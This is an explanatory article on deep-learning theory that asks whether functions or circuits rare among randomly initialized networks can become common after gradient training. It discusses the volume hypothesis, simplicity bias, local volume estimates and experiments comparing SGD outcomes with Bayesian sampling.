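# Can structures that are rare at initialization dominate after gradient training?

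## What it means for a function or circuit to be rare at initialization

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, which determine how it turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label. Engineers set the weights at random, and training then changes them little by little until the outputs match a set of examples. Random weights produce some functions often and others almost never, and researchers disagree about how far those initial odds decide what training produces. This matters for explaining why networks generalize, meaning that they give right answers on inputs outside the training examples. It also matters in AI safety, where some people infer the goals of a trained system from how many kinds of goal are possible.

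A network's starting weights are drawn at random from the initialization distribution. In the large language model described in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), every trainable parameter is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero and cut off at three standard deviations. The standard deviation is 0.5/√d, where d is the model's width (the length of the vectors that pass between its layers). At a width of 7,168, as in DeepSeek-V3, this is about 0.006. The weights therefore start as small positive or negative numbers, chosen without any information about the task.

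Training uses a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on the training set S. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples, calculates how the loss on that batch would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. The starting weights and the batches are both random, so two runs of the same recipe can end at different functions, and what training "usually" produces has to be described with probabilities.

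### Three probabilities

The definitions come from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020). They start from the parameter-function map M, which assigns to each setting of the weights θ the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function. In the paper's experiments, two networks count as computing the same function if they give the same labels on the training set S and on a fixed test set. With two possible labels and 100 test images, the networks that fit S can compute 2^100 different functions, or about 10^30. A larger test set would split each of these functions into finer ones, none more probable than the original, so a figure for rarity means little without the definition of "the same function" behind it.

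The prior probability is the chance that a network with fresh random weights computes f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

Here p is the initialization distribution, and the bracket equals 1 when the weights θ compute f and 0 otherwise. The integral is the probability that randomly initialized weights compute f.

The sampling posterior takes the data into account:

P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S)

P(S|f) is 1 if f gives the right answer on every training example and 0 otherwise. P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. The B stands for Bayes, because the formula is Bayes' rule. A crude way to sample from this distribution, called Guess and Check, is to draw random weights, discard the network if it makes a training error, and repeat until one fits. This takes 1/P(S) draws on average. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, call the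 method unfeasible for larger training sets because of the computation required. Guess and Check is a stronger standard of comparison than it sounds, since Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that randomly drawn networks that fit the training data can generalize when a small network explains the data.

P(S) is the same for every f, so conditioning on the data doesn't change the relative odds of two functions that both fit it. If one is a thousand times more likely than the other among random networks, it is also a thousand times more likely among random networks that fit the data.

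The optimizer probability describes actual training:

P_OPT(f|S) = ∫∫ 1[M(θ_end) = f] P_OPT(θ_end|θ_start, S) p(θ_start) dθ_start dθ_end

The middle factor is the chance that the optimizer, starting from θ_start, finishes at θ_end. Mingard and colleagues estimated P_OPT by training between 10,000 and a million networks from different random initializations and counting how often they produced each function. They normally stopped a run after the first epoch with no training errors, and they discarded runs that never reached that point. P_OPT therefore depends on both the optimizer and the stopping rule.

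P_B and P_OPT can disagree because training follows a path. The only property of the weights computing f that affects sampling is their total probability under the initialization distribution. Training also depends on what surrounds those weights and whether small downhill steps from a typical start lead to them. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) modelled the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. They found that, within a local area of weight space, SGD settles into a modified Bayesian posterior that gives less probability to places SGD cannot easily reach.

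### Rare among all networks, or rare among those that fit

Almost any function that a trained network computes is rare among random networks, because random networks rarely fit the data. The disputed question is whether training can still usually produce a function that is rare even among the random networks that do fit.

Suppose a network can compute only three functions, A, B and C. Only B and C fit the training data, and their prior probabilities are 10^-6 and 10^-9. Random sampling among fitting networks then returns C about 0.1% of the time (P_B). If 60% of training runs end at C (P_OPT), C's amplification ratio, P_OPT/P_B, is about 600.

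| Function | Fits the data? | Prior probability | Share of random networks that fit | Share of training runs | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | nearly 1 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| B | yes | 10^-6 | 99.9% | 40% | 0.4 |
| C | yes | 10^-9 | 0.1% | 60% | 600 |

To measure the effect of gradient training, we should compare trained networks with random networks that fit the data, not with all random networks. Sampling random networks until one fits, as Guess and Check does, already multiplies the prior of every fitting function by 1/P(S), here about a million. B is 400,000 times more common after training than in random networks, so training gave it less than half the share that sampling would have. C became 600 million times more common, about 600 times the increase that sampling would have produced.

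A function with a high ratio can still be rare after training. With a sampling posterior of 10^-12 and a ratio of 600, it would turn up in fewer than one run in a billion. To establish that something rare dominates after training, one must show both that P_B is small and that P_OPT is large.

A search algorithm can reliably find a kind of solution that is rare among all solutions, and this has been proved for the binary perceptron. This model is a single artificial neuron with n weights, each either +1 or −1, and a solution is a setting of the weights that classifies a collection of random patterns correctly. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, proved that nearly all solutions are isolated, meaning that reaching another solution requires flipping at least a fixed fraction of the weights. With high probability, non-isolated solutions make up at most e^(−c√n)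 of the total, for some positive constant c. Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, showed that if an algorithm sets the weights one at a time and never revises them, its chance of returning an isolated solution goes to zero as n grows. Yet when there are few enough patterns per weight, one such algorithm finds a solution almost every time. Those solutions must almost always be non-isolated, so the algorithm's amplification ratio for non-isolated solutions grows at least about as fast as e^(c√n). Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, had already shown that an efficient algorithm can find solutions in a rare connected cluster. None of these algorithms is gradient descent, and the rarity here is of a kind of weight setting, whereas P(f) concerns functions. The theorems show that such amplification is possible, but not how often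 it happens in ordinary networks.

### Whole functions, subnetworks and precursors

P(f) is about what the entire network computes. Much of the research on training is about circuits, which are sets of weights inside a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. A random network can contain a circuit in ways that P(f) does not reflect.

A large random network may contain a subnetwork that would perform the task if all the other weights were deleted. Suppose a given subset of weights has a one-in-a-million chance of being such a subnetwork. Among ten million independent subsets, the probability that at least one qualifies is 99.995%. Real subsets overlap, so the actual probability would differ, but such a subnetwork can still be almost certain to exist somewhere in the network even though any given subset is unlikely to be one. The full network computes something else because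 the other weights have a larger effect on its output.

A weak precursor is even fainter. Suppose a circuit needs a vector of 10,000 weights to point in a particular direction. The chance that a random vector's cosine with the target exceeds 0.9 (1 would be perfect alignment) is below one in 10^3,600. But the cosine will typically be around 0.01 in size, and in about half of all random networks it will have the right sign, so a slight lean towards the circuit is common. If training can enlarge that lean, the rarity of the finished circuit is a poor predictor of how often training will build it.

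The three probabilities also apply to circuits if we replace "the network computes f" with "the network contains this circuit". We then need a test for whether a circuit is present, and the same circuit can have very different priors under a strict test and a lenient one.

### Low-loss regions and basins of attraction

A low-loss region is a connected set of weights whose loss lies below a stated cutoff. A basin of attraction is the set of starting weights from which training ends at a given solution. Most of the weights in a basin of attraction can have high loss. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) distinguishes the two, but other papers often do not, so "basin volume" can mean the volume of either.

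A network with a single weight can show the difference and reproduce the numbers for A, B and C. Suppose the weight is equally likely to start anywhere between 0 and 1. The network computes B in an interval of length 10^-6 near 0.2, C in an interval of length 10^-9 near 0.7, and A everywhere else. The loss has a ridge at 0.4 and slopes down towards B on the left and C on the right. Gradient descent with small enough steps reaches B from every start below 0.4 and C from every start above it. C's low-loss region is a thousand times smaller than B's, but its basin of attraction is 1.5 times as large, so 60% of runs end at C.

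Mingard and colleagues describe P_OPT(f|S) as a measure of the size of f's basin of attraction, so the claim that training finds the solutions with the largest basins is close to true by definition. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) gave an early form of the volume idea in terms of basins, with those of good minima dominating those of poor ones. The claim about training becomes informative if the size of low-loss regions predicts the result, because one can in principle measure that size without training from every possible start.

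There is reason to expect low-loss regions to matter a great deal, because a minimum twice as flat along each of N parameters has 2^N times the volume (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*). In a network with a million weights, modest differences in width can change the volume by hundreds of thousands of orders of magnitude. Fan and colleagues add that one type of solution can also occupy more volume than another by having more minima, since many small minima can together outweigh a large one. The flatness of the loss at one point is a poor substitute for volume, because the same region can have flatter and sharper parts, as *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) explains.

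Scherlis and Belrose estimate local volume, the probability that random weights fall in the region around a given network where behaviour stays nearly the same. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, their estimate is one in 10^360,000,000. We can't infer anything about amplification from that number alone, because it compares the trained model with all random networks, most of which produce gibberish.

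### The volume hypothesis

The volume hypothesis holds that, among networks that fit the data, training mostly finds the kinds that fill the most weight space. If so, the network's design explains most of why training works well, and the optimizer only has to lower the loss. The name comes from *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang et al., 2023), which found that Guess and Check matched the test accuracy of SGD on very small training sets.

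The strong form of this claim, which Scherlis and Belrose spell out, is that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. The probability density of ending at weights θ is then proportional to ρ(θ) exp(−L(θ)), where ρ is the prior density and L is the loss. Two settings of the weights with the same loss and prior density would be equally likely results, and every function that fits perfectly would have an amplification ratio of 1. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. Their counterexample is a bowl-shaped loss that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. Gradient descent reduces the spread of the weights exponentially faster along the steep directions, so the resulting distribution does not match the posterior. Adding equal noise in all directions would make it match, but the noise in real SGD is stronger where the loss is steeper.

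The weaker form requires proportionality only between regions. A region with twice the prior probability should receive twice as many training runs, however unevenly those runs are spread within it. If B and C each fill one region, this form still predicts C in 0.1% of runs, and a result of 60% would refute it.

Scherlis and Belrose also offer a looser version, which tolerates some amplification. They split the log odds between two low-loss regions after training into a volume ratio, fixed by the initialization distribution, and a density ratio, which records how much training has concentrated probability in one region relative to the other. Taking the regions to be the weights that compute C and B, and using logarithms to base ten:

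log(60%/40%) = log(10^-9/10^-6) + log(1,500)

or about 0.18 = −3 + 3.18. The looser hypothesis is that the volume term is the larger of the two in size. Here it is slightly smaller, and so C overtakes B. Had the density ratio been 10 instead of 1,500, C would have come up in about 1% of runs. The strong hypothesis would be wrong by a factor of ten and volume would still have picked the winner. Evidence that training departs from the Bayesian posterior is thus much easier to come by than evidence that it reverses the initial odds.

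Pakman and colleagues define the hypothesis differently, as the claim that among networks with no training errors, those with low error on new data take up most of the volume. They are uneasy with volume as a basic explanation, because whether a network generalizes well depends on data outside the training set. They prefer to start from the bias of random networks towards simple functions, which can be stated without a test set, and treat the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of that bias.

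## How random weights spread probability over functions

Random weights make some functions more likely than others because far more weight settings produce them. Consider a single artificial neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its two weights and its bias (a constant added to the sum) can each be −1, 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. There are 27 settings, and 16 possible functions from two binary inputs to one binary output. Twelve settings make the neuron always output 0, and four make it always output 1. Eleven other functions, including AND and OR, have one setting each, and the remaining three have none. If all settings are equally likely, the two constant functions together have 59% of the probability.

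The constant functions have such high probability because they leave most of the weights free. With a bias of −1, the neuron outputs 0 for every input unless both weights are 1, so eight of the nine choices of weights give the same function. A function that depends on finer details of the input fixes more of the weights, so fewer settings compute it.

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) showed that this redundancy grows quickly with network size. A network with 10 inputs, one layer of 100 hidden neurons, and one output that takes a weighted sum of the hidden neurons' outputs has 1,100 weights. If each weight can take four equally likely values, one of them zero, any particular setting of the weights has a probability of 4^-1,100, or 2^-2,200. The network computes a function that needs only two hidden neurons whenever two neurons have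 the right incoming and outgoing weights and the other 98 outgoing weights are zero. This fixes 120 weights and leaves the other 980 free, so the function's prior probability is at least 4^-120, or 2^-240. For a function that needs 20 hidden neurons, the same count gives a lower bound of only 2^-600.

Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, attributes the bias to the fact that initialization constructs a function at random rather than picking one at random from a list of all functions. Random constructions rarely make every result equally likely. This is true of narrow networks too. In a narrow ReLU network without bias terms, each neuron outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. For a given input, each layer has some chance of outputting only zeros, and every later layer then does the same. With five neurons per layer the chance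 is 1 in 32, so after 100 layers the output has about a 96% chance of being zero.

### Measuring the bias

A computer can go through all 2^24 weight settings of one neuron with seven binary inputs and eight possible values per weight, and count how many give each function. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* uses this procedure. Larger networks require sampling. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a ReLU network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one binary output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3 × 10^38. They sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared.

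Some functions came up repeatedly in ten billion draws, whereas if all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never appear twice. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by frequency, the function at rank r had a probability close to 1/(r ln 2^128), or about 1/(89r), a formula with no adjustable constant. The most common function accounts for about 1% of all draws. If the pattern holds down to the last function, P(f) varies by 39 orders of magnitude, though ten billion draws are only enough to test the top ten or so of those orders.

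The frequent functions were simple, in the sense that the list of their 128 outputs compresses well. Valle Pérez and colleagues connected this with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) estimates f's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces f. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. The reasoning is that a short program can describe the network's design and initialization distribution. Given that program, we can assign every function a code of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, much as file compression gives short codes to frequent symbols. A function with probability 2^-20 therefore has a description of about 20 bits plus a fixed overhead, and a function with no description shorter than 100 bits can't have a probability much above 2^-100.

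The bound prevents complex functions from being common, but a simple function can still be rare. It also doesn't prove that a given network is biased at all, so evidence of bias has to come from sampling.

### How initialization and architecture change the bias

Complex functions are individually unlikely but very numerous. About 2^K functions have complexity K, so if each has a probability proportional to 2^-K, every level of complexity gets the same total probability. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found nearly this balance in ordinary random networks with seven binary inputs. If the bias toward simple functions were slightly weaker, with each function's probability falling as 2^(−0.9K), the functions of complexity 120 would together be about 2,000 times as likely as those of complexity 10.

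To weaken the bias, they used ten-layer networks with tanh neurons, whose output follows an S-shaped curve, and raised the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 8. Large weights make such a network chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. They estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that a random network was now far more likely to compute a complex one.

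Both kinds of network were then trained on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested on the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks that started in the chaotic regime made many more mistakes, and they typically learned functions more complex than the target. Networks with small initial weights typically learned functions simpler than the target. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), test error also rose with larger initial weights and more layers.

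Gradient training did not correct for a bad prior. The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the prior, since larger initial weights also change the path that training takes. Mingard and colleagues nonetheless attribute the effect to the prior, because predictions they computed from the prior and the data came close to what training produced.

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared many network designs without training them. They drew random weights, evaluated each network on a grid of inputs, and measured how much of its output was rapid oscillation. Almost every random ReLU network computed a smooth, simple function, regardless of depth or weight size. In networks with tanh or sine neurons, complexity rose sharply as depth or weight size increased. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduced complexity, while components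 that multiply internal signals together, as attention layers do, increased it. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a layer, removed the effect of weight size. Width made no difference. Random transformers, the design behind current language models, also produced low-complexity sequences.

The bias therefore depends on the network's design. Teney and colleagues built a network without it. With random weights, this network produces functions that contain all frequencies equally, like white noise. Gradient descent could train the network, but the network was useless in practice, so training did not supply the missing preference for simple functions.

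They also point out that complex functions need precisely adjusted weights, which random draws almost never produce but gradient descent can find. Finding such weights is not in itself amplification, since random networks that fit a complex data set also compute complex functions.

### How much data outweighs a small prior

A function can be extremely improbable among random networks and still be the one that pure sampling finds, given enough data. Suppose that a function f* gives the right answer on every input, and that a random network computes it with probability p. Guess and Check would take 1/p draws on average to find f*. Since f* always fits the training data, the search stops after at most about 1/p draws on average.

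A network that errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs has a chance of at most (1 − ε)^N of getting N random examples all right, and this is below e^(−εN). The chance that any of 1/p such networks passes is then at most e^(−εN)/p. That bound drops below 1 once

N > ln(1/p)/ε

and falls exponentially as N grows further. With p = 2^-100 and ε = 0.1, ln(1/p) is 69.3, so N is 693. The full theorem by Buzaglo and colleagues adds 3 ln(2/δ)/ε examples for a confidence of 1 − δ. For 95% confidence that is 111 more, or 804 in all.

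Drawing 2^100 random networks, or about 10^30, would take some 40 trillion years on a computer that tried a billion per second. But the number of examples needed depends only on the logarithm of the target's prior probability, so a target half as probable needs only seven more examples. Buzaglo and colleagues also bound the share of fitting networks that generalize badly. In the case above, with 2,000 examples, for nearly every training set, fewer than one in a billion of the random networks that fit would have an error above 10%.

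Thus, even if a target function f* has a prior probability of 2^-100, the functions that agree with it on at least 90% of inputs can dominate without gradient descent, because the data rule out their competitors. The sampled network might not compute f* itself, and the theorem does not give the relative probabilities of functions within this group.

Berchenko proved a similar result for random trees of AND and OR gates. Berchenko estimates that, with a million black-and-white images of 784 pixels each as examples, random trees that fit the data avoid overfitting if the target can be computed by a tree whose gates number on the order of 350,000. That estimate leaves out constant factors. With them included, the same argument guarantees 90% accuracy only if a tree of at most about 12,000 gates can compute the target.

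These results depend on how large p is. In the 100-neuron network described earlier, a target that needs two hidden neurons requires at most 1,774 examples for 90% accuracy with 95% confidence. For a target that only one of the 2^2,200 weight settings computes, the formula gives about 15,400 examples. ResNet-50, an image classifier, has a 25% error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that their theorem could account for that error rate only if a version with one-twentieth of the channels in each layer, about 159,000 parameters, could label the images correctly. Nobody knows whether such a network exists, and ordinary training might fail to find it if it did.

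*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the general form of this objection, that bounds of this kind are tight only when the models that fit the data are compressible under the prior. The bound explains good generalization only if we also assume that real-world targets are ones the network's design happens to make probable.

### Estimating the volume around a trained network

Researchers can't measure P(f) by sampling for networks of practical size, but they can start from a trained network and measure how far its weights can move before its behaviour changes. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, used this idea to estimate the volume of low-loss regions. Scherlis and Belrose developed it into a four-step method for estimating local volume.

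1. Choose a measure of change and a cutoff. Scherlis and Belrose use the KL divergence, which is zero when two networks give the same output probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ. Their usual cutoff is 0.01 nats, averaged over a set of inputs.
2. Pick a random direction in weight space and find, by binary search, the distance r at which the divergence reaches the cutoff.
3. Repeat this for many directions. The volume of the region is the average of r^n, where n is the number of weights, times the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1.
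4. To get a probability, weight each point along these lines by the initialization distribution. This also keeps the result finite when some weights have no effect at all, such as those attached to a pixel that is blank in every test image.

The estimate is almost always too low, because a few directions hold most of the volume. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid with a million axes, half of them of length 1 and half of length 0.1. Its volume equals that of a ball with radius 0.32, the geometric mean of the axes. But a random direction has a component along every axis, and the short axes limit the distance to the edge, so the measured radius is nearly always about 0.14. The ratio of these radii, raised to the millionth power, makes the estimate too small by about 350,000 orders of magnitude. The average over all possible directions would be right, but it depends on directions too rare to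 appear in any feasible sample.

Preconditioning reduces the error. Scherlis and Belrose stretch the random directions along the axes where the network is least sensitive, then divide each result by a factor that corrects for the stretching. Adam, a common variant of SGD, already stores running averages of squared gradients, which show roughly which axes to stretch along. The probability of overestimating by m orders of magnitude is at most 10^-m, so when two versions of the method disagree, the larger estimate is almost certainly more accurate. Scherlis and Belrose still don't know how close their best estimates are to the true values.

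Scherlis and Belrose's figure for Pythia 31M, one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), depends heavily on their cutoff of 0.01 nats. In their measurements, the volume shrank roughly as the cutoff to the power n/2, so a cutoff a hundred times stricter would shrink it by another 31 million orders of magnitude. The local learning coefficient is a similar exponent, but for loss instead of divergence. Many other regions also behave the same way as the one they measured. For example, reordering 1,000 neurons within a layer gives more than 10^2,500 settings of the weights that compute the same function.

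Pythia's local volume fell throughout training, steeply at first and then smoothly, so its behaviour became increasingly rare among random networks.

### Networks trained to generalize badly

Huang and colleagues used volume to explain why training avoids bad solutions. They produced bad solutions by "poisoning" the normal training loss with an added term that rewards wrong answers on a separate set of examples. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the normal and poisoned networks both classified every training image correctly, but the normal one reached 97.1% accuracy on the test images and the poisoned one 28.2%. The low-loss regions around good solutions had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than those around bad ones.

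In a simpler task with points on a spiral, Huang and colleagues started the poisoned training from successive stages of a normal training run, and it reached a bad solution close to each one. Distance from the starting weights therefore can't explain why ordinary training avoids bad solutions, so the difference in volume is a more plausible reason.

The comparison, though, measures the size of individual regions, not their number. SVHN's test set has 26,032 images in ten classes, so there are 10^26,032 ways to label it, nearly all of them bad. If most of these labellings had regions as large as the poisoned ones, the good solutions would not occupy most of the volume, even with an advantage of 10,000 orders of magnitude.

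Scherlis and Belrose repeated the test on an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters and again found a smaller local volume for the poisoned network. For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume, because the conflicting objective slowed its learning. Its volume dropped below the normal network's at around 30,000 steps, when the two networks' performance on new images also began to diverge strongly. They found the difference even when they measured volume on ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved alike.

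Fan and colleagues extended the poisoning test to MNIST and CIFAR-10 and got the same result, except for a few lightly poisoned CIFAR-10 networks. They also measured networks trained on more data with correct labels. These networks fit a small data set and generalize better than a network trained only on that set, but they occupy smaller regions of its loss landscape. A small volume therefore indicates a solution that training misses, whether that solution is better or worse than the usual ones. There were exceptions on the spiral task and in modular arithmetic, where some solutions that training found had smaller regions than the better ones it missed, possibly because the smaller regions are more numerous.

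Local volume alone does not determine the probability of a training outcome. Any particular sequence of 1.2 billion coin tosses has a probability of roughly one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), yet tossing a coin that many times always produces one such sequence. Similarly, every training run ends in some tiny region. The probability of an outcome depends on its basin of attraction, the set of starting weights that lead to it after training. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the volume of this set directly for a given behaviour. That volume would almost exactly equal the probability that SGD produces the behaviour, but they have not yet measured it.

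## Wide networks: does training find functions at the rate random sampling does?

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues counted how often repeated training runs produced each function and compared the counts with an estimate of the sampling posterior. Close agreement would mean that the bias toward functions that generalize is already present in the untrained network.

Their main experiment used MNIST, with even digits labelled 0 and odd digits labelled 1. They used SGD to train a million networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons, on 10,000 images. They identified each network's function by the labels it gave to 100 test images.

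### Estimating the sampling posterior with a Gaussian process

Guess and Check could not measure the rate for random sampling, because random networks almost never classify 10,000 images correctly. Mingard and colleagues instead used the network's infinite-width limit, where the posterior can be calculated.

A network's output is a weighted sum over the neurons in its last hidden layer. With many neurons and random weights, the central limit theorem applies. Over repeated draws of the weights, the output for one image follows a bell curve, and the outputs for several images follow a joint bell curve in which similar images tend to get similar outputs. This is a Gaussian process. Apart from its average, which is zero here, all it needs is a kernel K(x, x′), the covariance between the outputs for images x and x′. The kernel follows from the network's design, one layer at a time:

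K_next(x, x′) = σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(v)] + σ_b²

Here u and v are drawn from a joint Gaussian with the previous layer's covariances, φ is the function each neuron applies to its input, and σ_w and σ_b set the spread of the random weights and biases.

Taking the data into account is then a matter of linear algebra. Let y be the list of training labels, coded as +1 and −1. Let K be the covariances among the training images, K* those between test and training images, and K** those among the test images. Given the training labels, the 100 test outputs follow a joint bell curve with

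mean = K*(K + s²I)⁻¹ y

covariance = K** − K*(K + s²I)⁻¹ K*ᵀ

The constant s² allows a small error on the training outputs, and Mingard and colleagues set it to 0.002. Each draw from this distribution gives 100 numbers, whose signs label the test images. They estimated P_B from a million draws.

The formula is approximate in two ways. It requires training outputs close to +1 or −1, while Guess and Check requires only the right signs. The formula also treats a network with 1,024 neurons per layer as infinitely wide. Pakman and colleagues object that such approximations do not directly apply to finite, practical networks. The *Lecture notes* (2026) on Gaussian processes and feature learning derive the Gaussian process as the limit of the Bayesian posterior when training examples are few, but the MNIST experiment had about ten training images for every neuron in a layer.

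### How closely the two distributions matched

Both methods put about 90% of their probability on the same few tens of functions, out of roughly 10^30 that fit the training data. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the sampler's draws. The mean test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the sampler. For the common functions, the probabilities under SGD (P_OPT) and the sampler (P_B) typically differed by less than a factor of ten, while the average function that fits the data has a P_B of 10^-30.

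The match was worse outside this common set. About 2.3% of training runs ended at functions that never appeared in the sampler's million draws. The share of draws that returned a function seen only once gives an estimate of the total probability of the functions the sampler missed. There can have been at most about 1,300 such draws, one for each of the 913 shared functions plus the 400 or so draws that fell outside them. The missed functions therefore have an estimated combined sampling posterior of about 0.13% or less. Training amplified them as a group by a factor of about 17 or more, but they remained a small minority of outcomes.

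The experiment could have detected a rare function that training made common. If a function had a sampling posterior of 10^-20 and one training run in a thousand found it, it would have appeared about a thousand times among the trained networks and not at all among the sampler's draws. Each function that the sampler missed accounted for at most 2.3% of the runs, so none of them dominated.

The counts don't measure the amplification ratio of functions that neither method returned, which are nearly all of the 10^30. Mingard and colleagues calculated P_B for labellings with 0 to 100 errors and found that it fell roughly exponentially as errors increased. They could only conjecture that P_OPT does the same, because no feasible number of training runs would produce such functions.

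The agreement on 913 functions also amounts to fewer than 913 separate confirmations. The probability of misclassification varied by orders of magnitude between test images. Errors on different images were nearly independent, so multiplying the probabilities for single images gave a good estimate of the probability of a whole labelling. Much of the agreement therefore comes from training and sampling misclassifying the same few images about equally often.

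Networks that give the same 100 labels may also compute them with different circuits, so a rare circuit could become common in training without changing any of the counts. Doubling the test set to draw finer distinctions would roughly square the number of runs needed.

### Why a strong bias could survive training

Mingard and colleagues explain the match much as the looser volume hypothesis does. They argue that functions differ so much in volume that these differences usually outweigh any differences in how easily training reaches them. They compare this with evolution, where random mutation tends to reach common RNA structures first because so many genetic sequences produce them.

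This explanation predicts a worse match when the posterior is less biased. To test it, Mingard and colleagues replaced 20% of the MNIST training labels with random ones. The functions found by both methods still held 99.3% of the sampler's probability but only 24.3% of SGD's, so about three quarters of the training runs ended at functions that the sampler had not returned. On a test set of 50 images, SGD had an error rate of 13.4% and the sampler 5.8%, so the typical trained network differed from the typical sampled one. This experiment comes closest in the study to showing that outcomes unusual under sampling can become typical under training.

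The match also varied with the task and the amount of data:

| Task and optimizer | Training examples | Sampler's probability on shared functions | Training's probability on shared functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | 10,000 | 99.96% | 97.70% |
| MNIST with 20% random labels, SGD | 10,000 | 99.3% | 24.3% |
| MNIST, Adagrad | 1,000 | not reported | about 40% |
| Film reviews, Adadelta | 45,000 | 54.1% | 77.0% |
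| Radar signals from the ionosphere, Adam | 301 | 43.1% | 99.8% |

Adagrad, Adadelta and Adam are variants of SGD that adjust the step size for each weight. In the ionosphere experiment, nearly all training runs ended at functions the sampler also found, but those functions made up less than half of the sampler's distribution. The overlap depends partly on sample size, and the film review experiment, which used an LSTM (a network that reads text one word at a time), had only 2,200 training runs.

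### Optimizers and architectures

P_B does not depend on the optimizer, so any difference between optimizers is a departure from it. On MNIST with cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, mean test error was 1.02% with RMSprop (another variant of SGD), 1.23% with Adadelta, 2.20% with Adam and 2.63% with Adagrad. Adam's error also rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 images to 2.67% with batches of 512, and quadrupling the learning rate lowered that to 2.14%. With squared loss, however, larger batches gave lower error. Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects because P_OPT remained correlated with P_B throughout. The effects are small next to 30 orders of magnitude, but a factor of two is enough to change which function is most common when two leading candidates have similar probabilities.

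Changes to the architecture, by contrast, affected both distributions. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, Mingard and colleagues added max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest signal in each small patch, to a convolutional network. Test error with Adam fell from 2.25% to 1.96%, and the most common function with one error became more probable under both training and sampling. With squared loss, the sampler and SGD each returned the same single function more than 99% of the time.

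The comparisons with cross-entropy loss are less reliable as evidence about absolute probabilities. They required a further approximation, expectation propagation, which often gives values that are too low. Mingard and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying all the estimates for each task by a constant, which was 3.59 for MNIST, 97 for the ionosphere data and 115,000 for the film reviews. For the last two tasks, the results are much better evidence that training and random sampling rank functions similarly than that they find them with similar probabilities.

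One might object that training stops as soon as it makes no errors, at the edge of the region that fits the data, whereas a random draw can land anywhere inside. Defenders of the sampling picture reply that most of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies near its edge. The results support this reply, since training for 64 more epochs after reaching zero training error lowered test error modestly and brought P_OPT only slightly closer to P_B.

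### The objection from feature learning

Features are the intermediate properties that hidden layers compute, such as the presence of an edge in an image. In the standard infinite-width limit, each neuron contributes so little to the output that the network can fit the data without changing its features. The posterior for the hidden weights is then the same as their initial distribution. Real networks learn features, so critics doubt that a Gaussian process models these networks well.

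A match between training and sampling is unsurprising if features never change. Suppose we freeze the hidden layers at random values and train only the output weights, with squared loss and small steps. Gradient descent changes these weights only in directions that affect the training outputs, so their components in all other directions keep their random starting values. If the starting weights are normally distributed, the trained weights have exactly the same distribution as random output weights conditioned on fitting the data, so every function has an amplification ratio of 1.

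Defenders of the sampling picture reply that the Gaussian process is only a tool for estimating volumes, so it does not matter that it has no features of its own. They also argue that random sampling gives the same posterior whether one samples all the layers or freezes random hidden layers and samples only the last. On this view, features help a narrow network represent a function at all, but do not make it generalize better.

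The second reply works at infinite width but not in general. Suppose half of all random hidden layers have useful features and half have poor ones. A random output layer fits the data one time in a thousand with useful features and one time in a million with poor ones. If we sample whole networks and keep those that fit, we get a thousand with useful features for every one with poor features. If we instead freeze each random hidden layer and then search for an output layer that fits, half of the resulting networks have poor features. The two procedures agree only when all random hidden layers are about equally useful, as they are in the infinite-width limit. In a finite network, random sampling can therefore select features without any gradient descent.

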